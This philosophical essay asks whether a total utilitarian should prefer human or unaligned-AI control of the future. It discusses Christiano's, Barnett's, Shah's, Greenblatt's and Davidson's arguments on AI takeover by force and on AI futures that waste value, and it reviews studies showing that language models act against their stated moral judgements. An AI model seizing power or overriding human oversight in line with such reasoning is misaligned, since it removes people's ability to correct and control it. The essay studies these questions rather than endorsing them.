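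In Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare three possibilities under good conditions for reflection. Beings with different preferences might barely converge, so that a person could expect to agree only with someone almost exactly like herself. Humans might generally converge with each other but not with AIs or aliens. Or a fairly high proportion of humans, AIs and aliens might reach the same views.

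Reflection gives a utilitarian a reason to favour human values only if it would lead humans, but not other minds, to converge on views close to utilitarianism. If there is almost no convergence, other humans would waste the universe by her standards about as badly as AIs would. If AIs would converge on the same views as humans, they would do about as well as humans.

Many people believe in human-only convergence, where humans would come to agree with each other but not with other minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this less plausible than either of the alternatives. Since the best futures are such a narrow target, it would take something powerful to make different people converge on them, and they don't think shared human preferences are powerful enough. Very strong arguments might be, and so might the experiences themselves, if having a good experience inclines a being to believe that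 it is good. But an AI could presumably follow the same arguments, and a conscious AI might have the same experiences, so anything strong enough to make humans converge would probably make other minds converge with them.

A possibility can be the least likely of the three and still matter. Let $n$, $h$ and $b$ be the probabilities of almost no convergence, human-only convergence and broad convergence. Suppose a future is worth 1 to the utilitarian if the beings who run it converge with her, and 0.01 if they don't. The expected values of a human future and an AI future are

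$$0.01n + h + b \quad\text{and}\quad 0.01(n+h) + b$$

and the difference is $0.99h$. If $n = 0.5$, $h = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$, the human future is worth 0.505 and the AI future 0.406. These probabilities are only for illustration, and real convergence would come in degrees. But a utilitarian who gives human-only convergence a 10 percent chance has a substantial reason to prefer humans, while one who gives it a 0.1 percent chance has very little.

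MacAskill and Moorhouse would act mainly on the assumption that convergence is broad, because there is more to gain in that case. If there is almost no convergence, someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold might add a millionth of the value she could create if she had all the power. If convergence is broad, and a future in which humanity survives will achieve 10 percent of the possible value, she could add as much by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000. This is a good reason to give less attention to the case in which hardly anyone converges, but not to neglect the case in which only humans do, since a future run by humans would be worth just as much there as under broad convergence.

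A defender of human-only convergence could also point to experiences and traits that humans share but some other minds lack. Nearly everyone has felt pain, affection and grief, and was raised by other people. Carlsmith mentions that humans share bodies, genes, ways of thinking and a process of acculturation that AIs lack. These similarities might fix many of the free parameters before reflection begins. Two people with similar brains would probably react similarly to the same new experience. A mind without human emotions might understand every argument for compassion without becoming compassionate.

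Carlsmith doesn't think anyone has shown that humans are similar enough for their values to converge on reflection. He calls robust convergence among humans a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Classical utilitarians often think much like negative utilitarians, whose overriding concern is to prevent suffering, and even read similar blogs. But if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Shared emotions might not last through a long period of reflection either, since people may be able to redesign their own minds during it.

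The defender doesn't need humans to agree exactly, however. Carlsmith notes that if every small difference in values ruined the future, a person couldn't trust even her own later self, who might have read a book or fallen in love. He doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that turned it into paperclips, even if their values were not quite his. If the differences between humans turn out to do little harm, he suggests, that might also be a clue about how much harm the differences between humans and AIs would do.

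## Whether a utilitarian should still prefer human control

Even if humans would waste most of the universe, a utilitarian should want them to stay in control unless whoever replaced them would waste less. The most discussed replacement is an unaligned AI. Paul Christiano compared it with humans in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), six years before Barnett's essay.

### Children and corporations

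Christiano noticed that many people expect to be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as if they were our children. He thought it would be just as accurate to compare AIs with the corporations we create. We could then picture either artificial children or an automated PepsiCo spreading through space, the children making their own strange art and the company maximising its own strange version of profit. He thought neither comparison was good, and he warned against settling the matter by analogy.

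Christiano also distinguished between an AI whose welfare matters and an AI whose aims we would be glad to see achieved. The automated PepsiCo might be conscious, in which case it would be wrong to mistreat it, but it could still fill the galaxies with something worthless. In the long run, its aims matter more than its experience, because they determine what happens to everything else. Christiano worried that people would confuse the two, especially once companies can design AIs to attract sympathy, and that anyone who objected to handing the universe to such an AI might then look like a moral monster.

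Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. His guess was that unaligned AI would recover about 25 percent of the value we would lose by failing to align it, though he thought further reflection might move this to 0 or above 90 percent. On that guess, the average unaligned AI falls far short. (He was judging by his own values, and he finds literal total utilitarianism unappealing.)

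He did think some unaligned AIs would qualify. In his example, we run a computer simulation of the Earth until evolution produces an intelligent species. When its civilisation is almost as advanced as ours, we show its members the real world and let them take over. If every civilisation did this when it would otherwise risk extinction, each would lose its own planet and gain somebody else's, which seems better than a 10 percent chance of dying out. Selfish civilisations would accept a new world without giving up their own, so we would first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to others.

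Christiano admits that the plan is intractable and "completely insane". One commenter thought that predicting how an alien society would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI. But the example suggests that a good successor would need values that came from a process similar to the one that produced ours, and would need to treat strangers as it would like them to treat it. It could meet both conditions without sharing human preferences.

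### A million value systems

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, argued for human control in the comments on Barnett's essay. He thought it would be "pretty wild" for a utilitarian to prefer unaligned AIs, whose values we don't know, to humans, some of whom we know are utilitarians.

Shah illustrated this with a model that starts from Barnett's argument that an unaligned AI would learn human moral concepts from its training data. In the model, these concepts allow a million value systems, and humans hold 1,000 of them, including yours. An aligned AI gives each of the 1,000 equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000.

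An unaligned AI instead has $S$ value systems, which it draws at random from the million. The chance that yours is one of them is $S/1{,}000{,}000$, and if it is, it gets $1/S$ of the weight. The expected weight of your values is therefore

$$\frac{S}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{S} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

whatever $S$ is. You do a thousand times better with the aligned AI. This is because you already know that at least one human shares your values, namely you. Your values don't have to be popular, and other people's values don't have to be good.

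The size of the advantage depends on two assumptions. One is that the AI's values are no more likely to resemble human values than any others in the million. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that it draws only from the 1,000 that humans hold. The expected weight of your values is then

$$0.5 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

and the aligned AI is only about twice as good for you.

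The model also leaves out any value that other people's aims produce by your standards. If resources under any other value system yield a thousandth of what they would yield under yours, the human future achieves about 0.2 percent of the possible value and the AI future about 0.1 percent, so the factor of a thousand again shrinks to about two.

Shah meant the model to show only that, all else being equal, drawing values afresh is bad for someone who already has values. He didn't think it settled the real case, where other things won't be equal and how much a utilitarian should worry depends on how closely the new values correlate with the old.

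### The next generation

Barnett replied that Shah's argument seems to apply to children too. We know some people alive today are utilitarians, but not what the next generation will value. Utilitarianism barely existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago, so it could presumably disappear again. Barnett asked why a utilitarian who doesn't mind humans replacing each other every few decades should mind AIs replacing them.

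Shah agreed that drift in human values could be bad. He would be unhappy if future people thought that glory lay only in war and that they had a duty to enslave their enemies. But he expected his values to be closer to those of future humans than to those of an unaligned AI, because he shares much more background with the humans. This could be true even if values aren't innate, since some values might help almost any human culture to survive but do nothing for a society of AIs.

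Barnett then offered three other scenarios: people start genetically engineering their children, upload their minds to computers, or receive conscious aliens of human-level intelligence through a portal. Shah thought the first two would be broadly fine, because he would still expect the resulting values to correlate strongly with ours. He worried more about the aliens, whom he considered worse than an unaligned AI of similar ability because we would have less control over them. So he prefers humans because he treats shared background as evidence of shared values, not because of their species, and he would drop that preference if the evidence pointed the other way.

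A total utilitarian might also have mixed feelings about keeping values as they are. If hardly anyone was a utilitarian 1,000 years ago, then today's utilitarians exist because values changed. Locking in humanity's values in the year 1000 would have kept them rare.

### Pyramids

Whether another set of minds would include more utilitarians than humanity does, or fewer, depends on why some humans are utilitarian. Barnett thinks utilitarianism is a simple idea that many kinds of minds might reach. Humans are not very utilitarian, so he sees no reason to think their level is unusually high. He draws an analogy with pyramids. Humans aren't obsessed with building them, and many civilisations would discover such a simple shape, so we might expect AIs or aliens to be at least as interested in pyramids as we are.

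Shah drew the opposite conclusion from the same example. He guessed that humans built pyramids because they were especially easy to build at the time, and that AIs would probably build fewer because they wouldn't have that reason. Barnett pointed out that humans no longer have that reason either. Shah replied that some humans want to maximise well-being but, as far as he knows, none want to maximise pyramids, so humans have a head start with well-being that they don't have with pyramids.

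More importantly, Shah thought simplicity couldn't fully explain why some humans are utilitarians. The fact that humans feel pleasure, pain and empathy also seemed important to him. If an AI lacks any of these, it may understand utilitarianism without wanting to act on it.

Barnett expected AIs to have most of what Shah thought necessary. He thought they would probably be conscious, and that they would have cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others are experiencing, because it is useful. They might not have affective empathy, the sharing of others' feelings. But Barnett doubted that this matters much, because utilitarianism is, anecdotally, more common among autistic people, whom psychologists often describe as having less affective empathy. Shah replied that almost all humans have some. We can't draw conclusions about minds with none from a pattern among people who have more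 or less of it.

I don't think the anecdote is much evidence for either side, and nobody can check these claims against a sample of non-human intelligent species.

### Arguments that run both ways

Shah tested several of Barnett's arguments by reversing them. Barnett had said that humans have many anti-utilitarian intuitions which AIs might lack. Shah replied that humans also have utilitarian intuitions which AIs might lack, and that an AI without those won't be a utilitarian, whether or not it has the opposing ones. Barnett had also suggested that AIs might care more about reproduction than humans, who seem to prefer small, rich populations. Shah replied that AIs might care less, since a large majority of humans have at least one child. Barnett thought the reversed arguments were weaker than the originals, but didn't explain why in the exchange.

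One of his arguments is harder to reverse. AIs could probably fit more well-being into each unit of matter than humans can. Shah agreed, but objected that this doesn't make AIs any more likely to be utilitarians. That is true, but AIs who cared only about themselves might still produce more well-being than selfish humans would. The advantage disappears if humans also create digital minds, which they may or may not want to do.

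By the end, Barnett and Shah disagreed less than their tone suggested. Barnett accepted that there are weak reasons to think humans would be more utilitarian than unaligned AIs. Shah accepted that the value of alignment is very uncertain for a total utilitarian and could plausibly be negative. Barnett put the probability of a negative value above 30 percent, and perhaps above 40. He suggested that someone might start out 50 percent confident that humans are more utilitarian, rise to 65 percent after hearing Shah's argument, and drop to 60 percent after hearing his own.

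But a total utilitarian also needs to know how large the difference is. Suppose a human future would certainly achieve 1 percent of the possible value, while an AI future has a 60 percent chance of achieving 0.1 percent and a 40 percent chance of achieving 10 percent. The AI future has an expected value of

$$0.6 \times 0.1\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 4.06\%$$

so she should prefer it, even though humans would probably do better. She should prefer humans only if the chance of the 10 percent outcome is below about 9 percent. When humans achieve so little, there is more room for a replacement to improve on them than to do worse. (The example leaves out AI futures that contain more suffering than happiness.)

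Greenblatt's estimates, by contrast, favor human control. He guessed that, by his standards, control by other humans would reduce the value of the future by a factor of 5 to 20, and control by unaligned AIs by a factor of 20 to 100. If we take 10 and 50, humans achieve 10 percent of the possible value and AIs 2 percent. The AI future is then worth a fifth as much as the human one, which is close to Christiano's guess that unaligned AI would be worth a quarter as much as aligned AI. Both figures are intuitions, so their similarity isn't strong evidence.

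### Which unaligned AI

Much of the disagreement came from the word "unaligned". Barnett used it to mean the AIs that companies would build if every alignment researcher quit tomorrow. Engineers would still train them to be agreeable and useful, because nobody would buy them otherwise. He compared them to employees, who don't share all their employer's aims but are usually cooperative and fit into the surrounding culture.

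Shah replied that if the AIs had gone through that much training in good behaviour, he might well agree with Barnett, but he would say that alignment had mostly succeeded in that case. Greenblatt was asking about AIs that had seized power despite human resistance. An AI that does this has probably not turned out as its developers intended, so we can infer little about it from the fact that most AIs are polite.

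A utilitarian could therefore be relaxed about AIs gradually gaining influence in a society that keeps its laws and institutions, and still be alarmed by an AI that takes over by force.

### If machines might not be conscious

For a hedonist, an AI future is worth nothing if nobody in it has any experiences. Barnett thinks consciousness is probably common among intelligent minds. Octopuses seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Leading theories also tend to explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way.

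Shah was less sure. Evolution had to fit learning and thinking into the same brain, and pleasure and pain may be how animals learn while they act. In current AI systems, most learning happens in a separate training process, and the system never receives the reward signal as something it could feel. He gave this kind of explanation perhaps a 20 percent chance of being right, and called the number very made-up.

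Doubts of this size about AI consciousness don't decide whether a human or an AI future is better. Suppose humans are certain to be conscious and AIs are 70 percent likely to be. An AI future is then as good in expectation as a human one if it would contain $1/0.7$, or about 1.4, times as much well-being when the AIs are conscious. Factors of ten or a hundred elsewhere in the argument matter far more. The doubt also applies to human futures if most of the people in them would be digital. But humans might be more likely to check whether digital minds are conscious, since they know from their own case that experience exists and matters.

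Consciousness could also make an AI future worse. Commenters on Christiano's and Barnett's essays pointed out that pain, fear and stress may be useful for controlling behaviour. An AI indifferent to suffering might create huge numbers of workers who suffer. A total utilitarian would prefer that those workers were unconscious.

### What language models say about utilitarian dilemmas

Barnett guessed in 2024 that GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average human. Researchers have since tested that model with the questionnaire on impartial beneficence and instrumental harm that Kahane and colleagues developed. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, asked 15 language models how strongly they agreed with its nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. A model's answer can depend on the order of the options, so they worded the instructions in six ways,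 some of them with the scale reversed, and averaged the results. Each model answered every version ten times, which gave $9 \times 6 \times 10 = 540$ answers per model. A selection of the averages:

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
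| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |

Barnett's guess was wrong on this measure. GPT-4 endorsed beneficence about as much as lay people did, and accepted harm much less. Ten of the 15 models endorsed beneficence significantly more than lay people did, but many of these were small, and larger models tended to score closer to humans. Of the 11 models that gave consistent answers about harm, nine accepted it less than lay people did. Marraffini and colleagues found similar results when they tested nine models on 90 new statements written by GPT-4 and reviewed by three experts on utilitarianism.

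A total utilitarian would care more about the models' beneficence, which varied widely, than about their reluctance to cause harm. But all of these models are now several generations old, so we can't infer from their scores how current systems would answer.

Later studies make it harder to read such scores as a model's settled view. *MAEBE* (2025) reused the benchmark with doubly inverted questions to check whether models respond to the wording or the content. It also tested groups of models, which matters because the members of an AI society would talk to each other. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that groups judge in a more utilitarian way than single models do. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes two versions of GPT-4o, one set up to answer as a utilitarian and the other as a deontologist, who judges acts by rules and duties. A validation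 study confirmed that both did so reliably. If a developer can get either answer from the same model, the answer may reflect the developer's choices more than any tendency of intelligent machines.

### From judgement to conduct

A model's stated moral judgements are also an unreliable guide to its actions. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares how a model judges a situation as an observer with what it chooses when it is the one acting, so any gap means that it acted against its own judgement. The study attributes the difference between models that follow their judgements and models that don't to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of decisions in healthcare, cites earlier work that also found that models' decisions diverged from their stated moral positions.

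*Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes this gap using the economists' distinction between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which show in their choices. The distinction is hard to apply to a model because many tests of its "choices" just ask it more questions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model what is right, what people would do, and what it would do itself (for example, "Do you report?"), but the answer to the last question is still a prediction. The answer format also matters, because forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a preference when it has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer that two actions are equally good or that it depends, whereas an earlier test forced them to pick one.

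Games with payoffs come closer to measuring how models behave. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models played social dilemmas in which the moral choice conflicted with the profitable one. All of them cooperated more when the game had a moral setting, and earned relatively less as a result. No model cooperated at a very high rate. GPT-4o cooperated fairly often in the moral versions, while Qwen3 and two DeepSeek models mostly pursued the payoff.

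So a high score for beneficence would be weak evidence that an AI would use a galaxy well. A high score would be weak evidence about people too, as their modest donations suggest, but we have thousands of years of evidence about how humans behave with power. No study has tested what a model does when it no longer depends on anyone's approval.

### A human dictator

That human record is not reassuring. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) asks what would happen if one person or a small group used AI to seize control of the world. He judges outcomes by ordinary human moral standards, so a total utilitarian can't simply adopt his conclusions, but she can still use his reasoning about which agents seize power.

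Davidson starts by comparing a typical AI with a typical human, and expects the AI to behave better. Evolution favoured humans who were selfish when they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from selfishness. Developers can watch an AI far more closely during training and try to reward only good behaviour. He thought the AIs of early 2025 were more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

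But we should compare the AIs and humans that would take over the world, and these aren't typical of either group. Suppose half of all possible AIs score 10 for the quality of their values and half score −6, while half of humans score 3 and half −1. AIs average 2 and humans average 1. But if only the worse half of each group would seize power, an AI that did so would score −6 and a human −1, so the human would be better. Davidson makes this point with a graph. We know less about what AIs will value than about what humans value, so learning that an AI has seized power should lower our opinion of its values more than learning the same about a human.

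He then argues that the graph exaggerates. Whether someone seizes power depends largely on whether they respect laws and other people's rights, and only partly on what they want for the distant future. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but they might still have succeeded in giving it fairly good aims. A human who takes over is likely to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and might be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI. Davidson also expects a human to make more disastrous mistakes than an AI, for example in dealing with threats, unless the human follows AI advice.

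Against this, he notes that a dictator who already has everything may have little reason to mistreat people. He also notes that developers may train future AIs mainly on automated tasks such as programming. This training would reward traits like using resources efficiently and finishing on time, and an AI with those drives might do something almost worthless with the universe. Overall, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, though he presents this as a rough note. In the comments on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader recalled that he and others had previously concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

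For a total utilitarian, the case against control by a dictator is stronger than the case against control by humans in general. Shah's argument relied on the utilitarian's values being among those that shape the future. A single ruler probably wouldn't share those values, and utilitarians would have nobody else to trade with. "Human control" could mean rule by one person or a world where billions of people each have some power, and a utilitarian has much more reason to want the second.

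### Keeping the choice open

Christiano thought we should strongly prefer aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor. People who keep control can hand it over later, but once they hand it over, they probably can't take it back. A total utilitarian would also lose very little by waiting, for the reasons Bostrom gave for putting safety before speed.

A commenter put a similar argument to Barnett, who answered that it assumes human values are special. The people alive today will die and leave the world to successors in any case, and those successors could be humans or AIs. Greenblatt thought the underlying difficulty was that an option is worth having only if the people who hold it would use it well. Keeping humans in charge preserves an option they will never use if they spend everything on themselves and never ask whether another kind of mind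 would do better.

But the option doesn't need to be very likely to succeed. Suppose humans would otherwise achieve 1 percent of the possible value, and there is a 10 percent chance that they eventually create successors who achieve half of it. Their control is then worth

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 5.9\%$$

which is more than the 4.06 percent that an AI future was worth in the earlier example. With a 5 percent chance it would be worth 3.45 percent, and she should prefer the AI. A utilitarian who wants humans to keep control therefore has to believe that they might one day choose something better than what they want now.

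## Whether non-utilitarian preferences count in the utilitarian sum

People's current preferences could also matter in their own right. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, people who want a forest left alone are better off when developers leave it alone. A total utilitarian would have to count that benefit even if she thought their reasons were bad, so she might have to respect some human values that conflict with her theory.

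### Feelings and wishes

A hedonistic utilitarian counts only the feelings that result when a preference is satisfied or frustrated. If a woman is miserable for a month because a developer has cleared a forest she wanted preserved, her misery counts as much as equal misery with any other cause. If she never finds out, or dies first, a hedonist sees no loss to her. A convincing lie that the forest was still standing would do her as much good as its survival, provided she never discovered the truth. The same applies to much of what people want for distant galaxies, since nobody alive today is likely to learn what happens there.

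The economist John Harsanyi defended preference utilitarianism in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He wrote that when he gives a friend a present, his main purpose is to please the friend, and his own pleasure is secondary. He thought that only a person's own wants can settle what is good for her. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he added that people want actual success and love, a point much like that of Nozick's experience machine. Other utilitarians are less sure. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) reports strong intuitions on both sides, though he may lean towards idealised preferences.

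Harsanyi counted only informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, wrongly believing that it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A. People might also give up some moral preferences, perhaps including the wish to leave the forest alone, if they were informed in this sense.

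### Nine people and a habitat

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett imagined data centres on protected land, running immense numbers of conscious AIs. In a smaller example, nine people each have a moral preference that a habitat be left alone, and satisfying it would give each person 3 units of well-being. Developing the habitat would create new beings with 20 units of well-being in total. The example leaves out the animals and assumes that nothing else is at stake.

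| | Leave it alone | Develop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting the moral preferences | 9 × 3 = 27 | 20 |
| Excluding them | 0 | 20 |

A preference utilitarian should leave the habitat alone if she counts the moral preferences and develop it if she excludes them. For a hedonist, the answer depends on how upset the nine people would be. If the news would lower each person's happiness by 1 unit, the total loss is 9 units and the hedonist should develop it too.

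Harsanyi would find the figure of 3 units by asking what people would risk. Suppose a man pays $5 for a one in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, but Harsanyi infers that winning must matter to the man at least 1,000 times as much as losing the $5. Similarly, if someone would accept up to a 3 percent chance of losing something worth 100 units to her to save the habitat, saving it is worth 3 units to her.

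If the new beings would have 20 million units of well-being instead of 20, she should develop the habitat whether or not the moral preferences count. The total in favor of developing it is 20 million, and the total against is 27 if those preferences count and zero if they don't. More than 6.6 million people would need to share the preference to change the result.

That many people might well share this preference, since many value nature for its own sake. If all eight billion people alive today shared it, satisfying it would give them 24 billion units of well-being in total. But on Bostrom's figures, a single star could power $10^{25}$ simulated minds. Even if each mind had just 1 unit of well-being, together they would have about 400 trillion times as much.

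Future people will have moral preferences too, and there could be as many of those as there are future people. Suppose that $N$ people live on a tenth of the available resources and want the rest left wild. The rest could support $9N$ more people, each with well-being $w$. If the preference is worth $p$ to each of the $N$ people, leaving the rest wild is better only if

$$pN > 9Nw, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 9w$$

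Each of them would have to gain more from the wilderness than nine whole lives are worth. A utilitarian who could choose which people to create could also easily avoid the conflict by creating people who like having neighbours.

### Counting twice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought utilitarians should ignore moral preferences like these even when the numbers are small. Chang's law review article *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) sets out Dworkin's argument and the replies to it. Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what I get or do, from external preferences, about what other people get or do. For example, a white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because this improves his chances of getting in, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one.

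Dworkin argued that utilitarianism is attractive because it treats everyone's wishes equally. But if external preferences count, a person's prospects depend partly on how much other people like or respect her. He called this a form of double counting.

The charge of double counting fits some cases well. Suppose a doctor can treat only one of two patients. Treatment is worth 15 units to a man with no friends and 10 units to a woman with ten friends, each of whom has a preference worth 1 unit that she get it. Counting the friends' preferences raises her total to 20, so she gets the treatment although it is worth more to him. The sum counts her benefit once as her own and again through her friends' preferences. For this reason, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng would leave concern for other people's welfare out of the sum.

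The charge of double counting fits the habitat case less well, because each of the nine people has one preference, which counts once, and nobody else's benefit counts twice. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin that ignoring such preferences would be undercounting, which denies equal respect to the people who hold them. Chang agrees that counting them looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it.

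Dworkin's fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. A utilitarian believes that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so she must think the Nazi's theory is false, and Dworkin thought it would be inconsistent for her to help put it into effect. But this argument applies to any moral theory that competes with utilitarianism, including humane ones. It would also exclude preferences based on the belief that wild places matter in themselves.

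Chang doubts there is a real contradiction. A utilitarian can think a moral view is false, try to talk people out of it, and still count their preferences while they hold it. But her judgement of what is best would then depend partly on which mistaken theories are popular. The psychologist Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, avoids this dependence by asking which moral norms people would endorse if they had no moral commitments yet. He argues that they would choose norms that satisfy their nonmoral goals. Under this approach, a utilitarian would count the nine people's enjoyment of the habitat but not their moral belief about it.

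### Ill will

Harsanyi at first proposed a narrower exclusion, leaving out only antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi still counted the sadist as a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", so the sadist's other preferences, such as his wish for a good dinner, would count.

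Excluding some preferences is tempting in cases like Bernard Williams's, where a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable, and a utilitarian calculation might favour removing the minority. This is a problem for hedonists too, because the majority's discomfort is a real feeling. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that no actual Nazis had desires intense enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang points out that the desires needn't be intense if there are enough Nazis. If removal takes 10,000 units from each victim and gives each bigot 1 unit, it increases the total once there are more than 10,000 bigots for every victim. Giving the bigots' preferences a hundredth of their normal weight would raise the threshold to a million, and only excluding those preferences completely would eliminate it.

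Harsanyi's narrower rule wouldn't exclude the nine people's preference about the habitat, because they bear no one ill will. But he later wrote that a society's total utility should leave out all external preferences. He also expected a sensible person to give very low priority anyway to wishes about the distant future or remote parts of the universe, though a total utilitarian who cares about what happens in other galaxies might not.

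### Filters

The political theorist Robert Goodin called such rules "input filters" because they remove some preferences before anyone adds up the rest, which he compared to laundering. As Chang explains, Goodin hoped to justify the filters by the logic of adding up preferences. If we add up people's preferences out of concern for all of them, we already have a reason to ignore a preference that someone count for less.

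The obvious objection to filtering preferences is that utilitarianism was supposed to do without a standard for judging people's satisfactions. The economist Amartya Sen illustrated the consequence with two outcomes that have identical levels of well-being. In one, a government has taken money from a rich person and given it to a poor one. In the other, it has let the poor person torture the rich one, and the poor person has enjoyed this as much as he would have enjoyed the money. Anyone who looks only at well-being must call these outcomes equally good. Distinguishing them requires a filter that depends on where the well-being came from. Chang, who favours excluding external preferences, accepts that the resulting theory is no longer utilitarian, but thinks it stays closer to the ideal of equal concern that made utilitarianism appealing.

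A utilitarian could exclude the habitat preference, without judging it, by denying that satisfying it makes the nine people better off. Derek Parfit and others have suggested that only desires about a person's own life should affect how well that life goes. Voorhoeve describes Richard Arneson's similar view that welfare is the satisfaction of a person's ideally rational, self-regarding preferences. *Should we all be welfare economists?*, an essay on law and welfare, observes that people may rationally value some things more than their own well-being. The nine people might say that they want the habitat left alone for its own sake and would accept being worse off to save it. If so, Harsanyi's test of what people would risk shows how much they care about the habitat, which may differ from how much it benefits them.

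This seems a better reply than Dworkin's for a total utilitarian, because she can keep her rule that all well-being counts equally. But she still has to decide which desires are about a person's own life, and many are only partly so. The economists and legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell describe an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the money alone but does because she likes to please an audience. If the singer's wish to please other people counts for nothing, then performing makes her worse off, and a planner should stop her. Chang makes the same point about environmentalists who find recycling satisfying. He proposes counting people's moral convictions about how they want to live, but not their convictions about how others should live.

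By that rule, part of the preference about the habitat might count. Suppose that 2 of each person's 3 units come from wanting to walk in wild country, and the other unit comes from believing that such places should exist. Only $9 \times 2 = 18$ units remain, against 20 for development. If the walks were worth 2.5 units to each person, the total would be 22.5 and the habitat would stay.

### If everyone agreed

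Ignoring moral preferences can also lead to an outcome that nobody wants. Suppose a road through the habitat would save each of ten residents time worth 2 units, but each has a moral preference, worth 3 units, against building it. All ten would rather not have the road. A utilitarian who excludes their moral preferences counts only the gain of 20 units and builds it.

Her decision violates the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is better. In Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, the same principle serves as an argument against fairness. They found that every leading notion of fairness they examined conflicted with it. Kaplow and Shavell (2003), in *Fairness versus Welfare*, concluded that policy should depend entirely on individuals' well-being, and that most notions of fairness should have no independent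 weight. (They aren't strict utilitarians, since they allow the distribution of well-being to matter.)

They do count what they call tastes for fairness. If someone is better off living under rules she considers fair, that benefit counts like any other. A taste for wilderness could count in the same way. If the population is fixed and all preferences are included, an outcome that everyone prefers gives everyone higher well-being, so the sum must be higher too. The residents' refusal of the road would then be the best outcome by utilitarian standards, even if none of them were utilitarians. But it would be best only because they want it, so the case for leaving the habitat alone would disappear if they stopped caring about it.

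Chang thinks a theory can respect unanimous preferences and still exclude external ones when people disagree, by giving the Pareto principle priority. This solves the problem of the road, but it makes the result depend heavily on one person. If an eleventh resident moves in who has no moral objection and would save a few seconds by using the road, the preferences of the other ten no longer count, although they decided the matter before. Chang accepts that his proposals break some conditions that theorists often impose on such rules, but he considers those conditions too strict.

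Unanimity also means less when a decision affects who will exist. Everyone now alive might agree to leave the galaxies empty. The people who could have lived there can't object, but a total utilitarian counts the well-being they would have had, which could outweigh the wishes of everyone alive. This doesn't settle whether existing people have claims that don't depend on the sum.

### The preferences of other minds

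If satisfying a preference is good for whoever has it, human moral preferences count in the sum but get no special weight, because other beings' preferences count too. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett adds that AIs would probably satisfy their own preferences whether or not these matched ours. Ten AIs that each have a preference worth 3 units for clearing the habitat would outweigh the nine humans by 30 to 27, even without counting the new beings.

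Counting non-utilitarian preferences could also put humans in danger. Suppose there are $10^{23}$ digital minds, and each has a preference worth a billionth of a unit that there be no humans, for a total of $10^{14}$ units. If eight billion humans would each lose 1,000 units by being removed, the total loss is $8 \times 10^{12}$, less than a tenth as much. Harsanyi's narrower rule might not help, because the digital minds needn't be malicious and might just find biological life untidy. Excluding all external preferences would protect the humans, but it would also exclude their moral preference that wild places be left alone.

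## Whether shared intuitions are evidence against utilitarianism

So far, other people's moral views have mattered to the total utilitarian because of what those people would do, or because acting on the views might make somebody better off. But the views could also be true. If most people think a universe packed with copies of one blissful mind would be a poor one, they may have noticed something total utilitarianism leaves out, and the value she accuses them of wasting may not exist.

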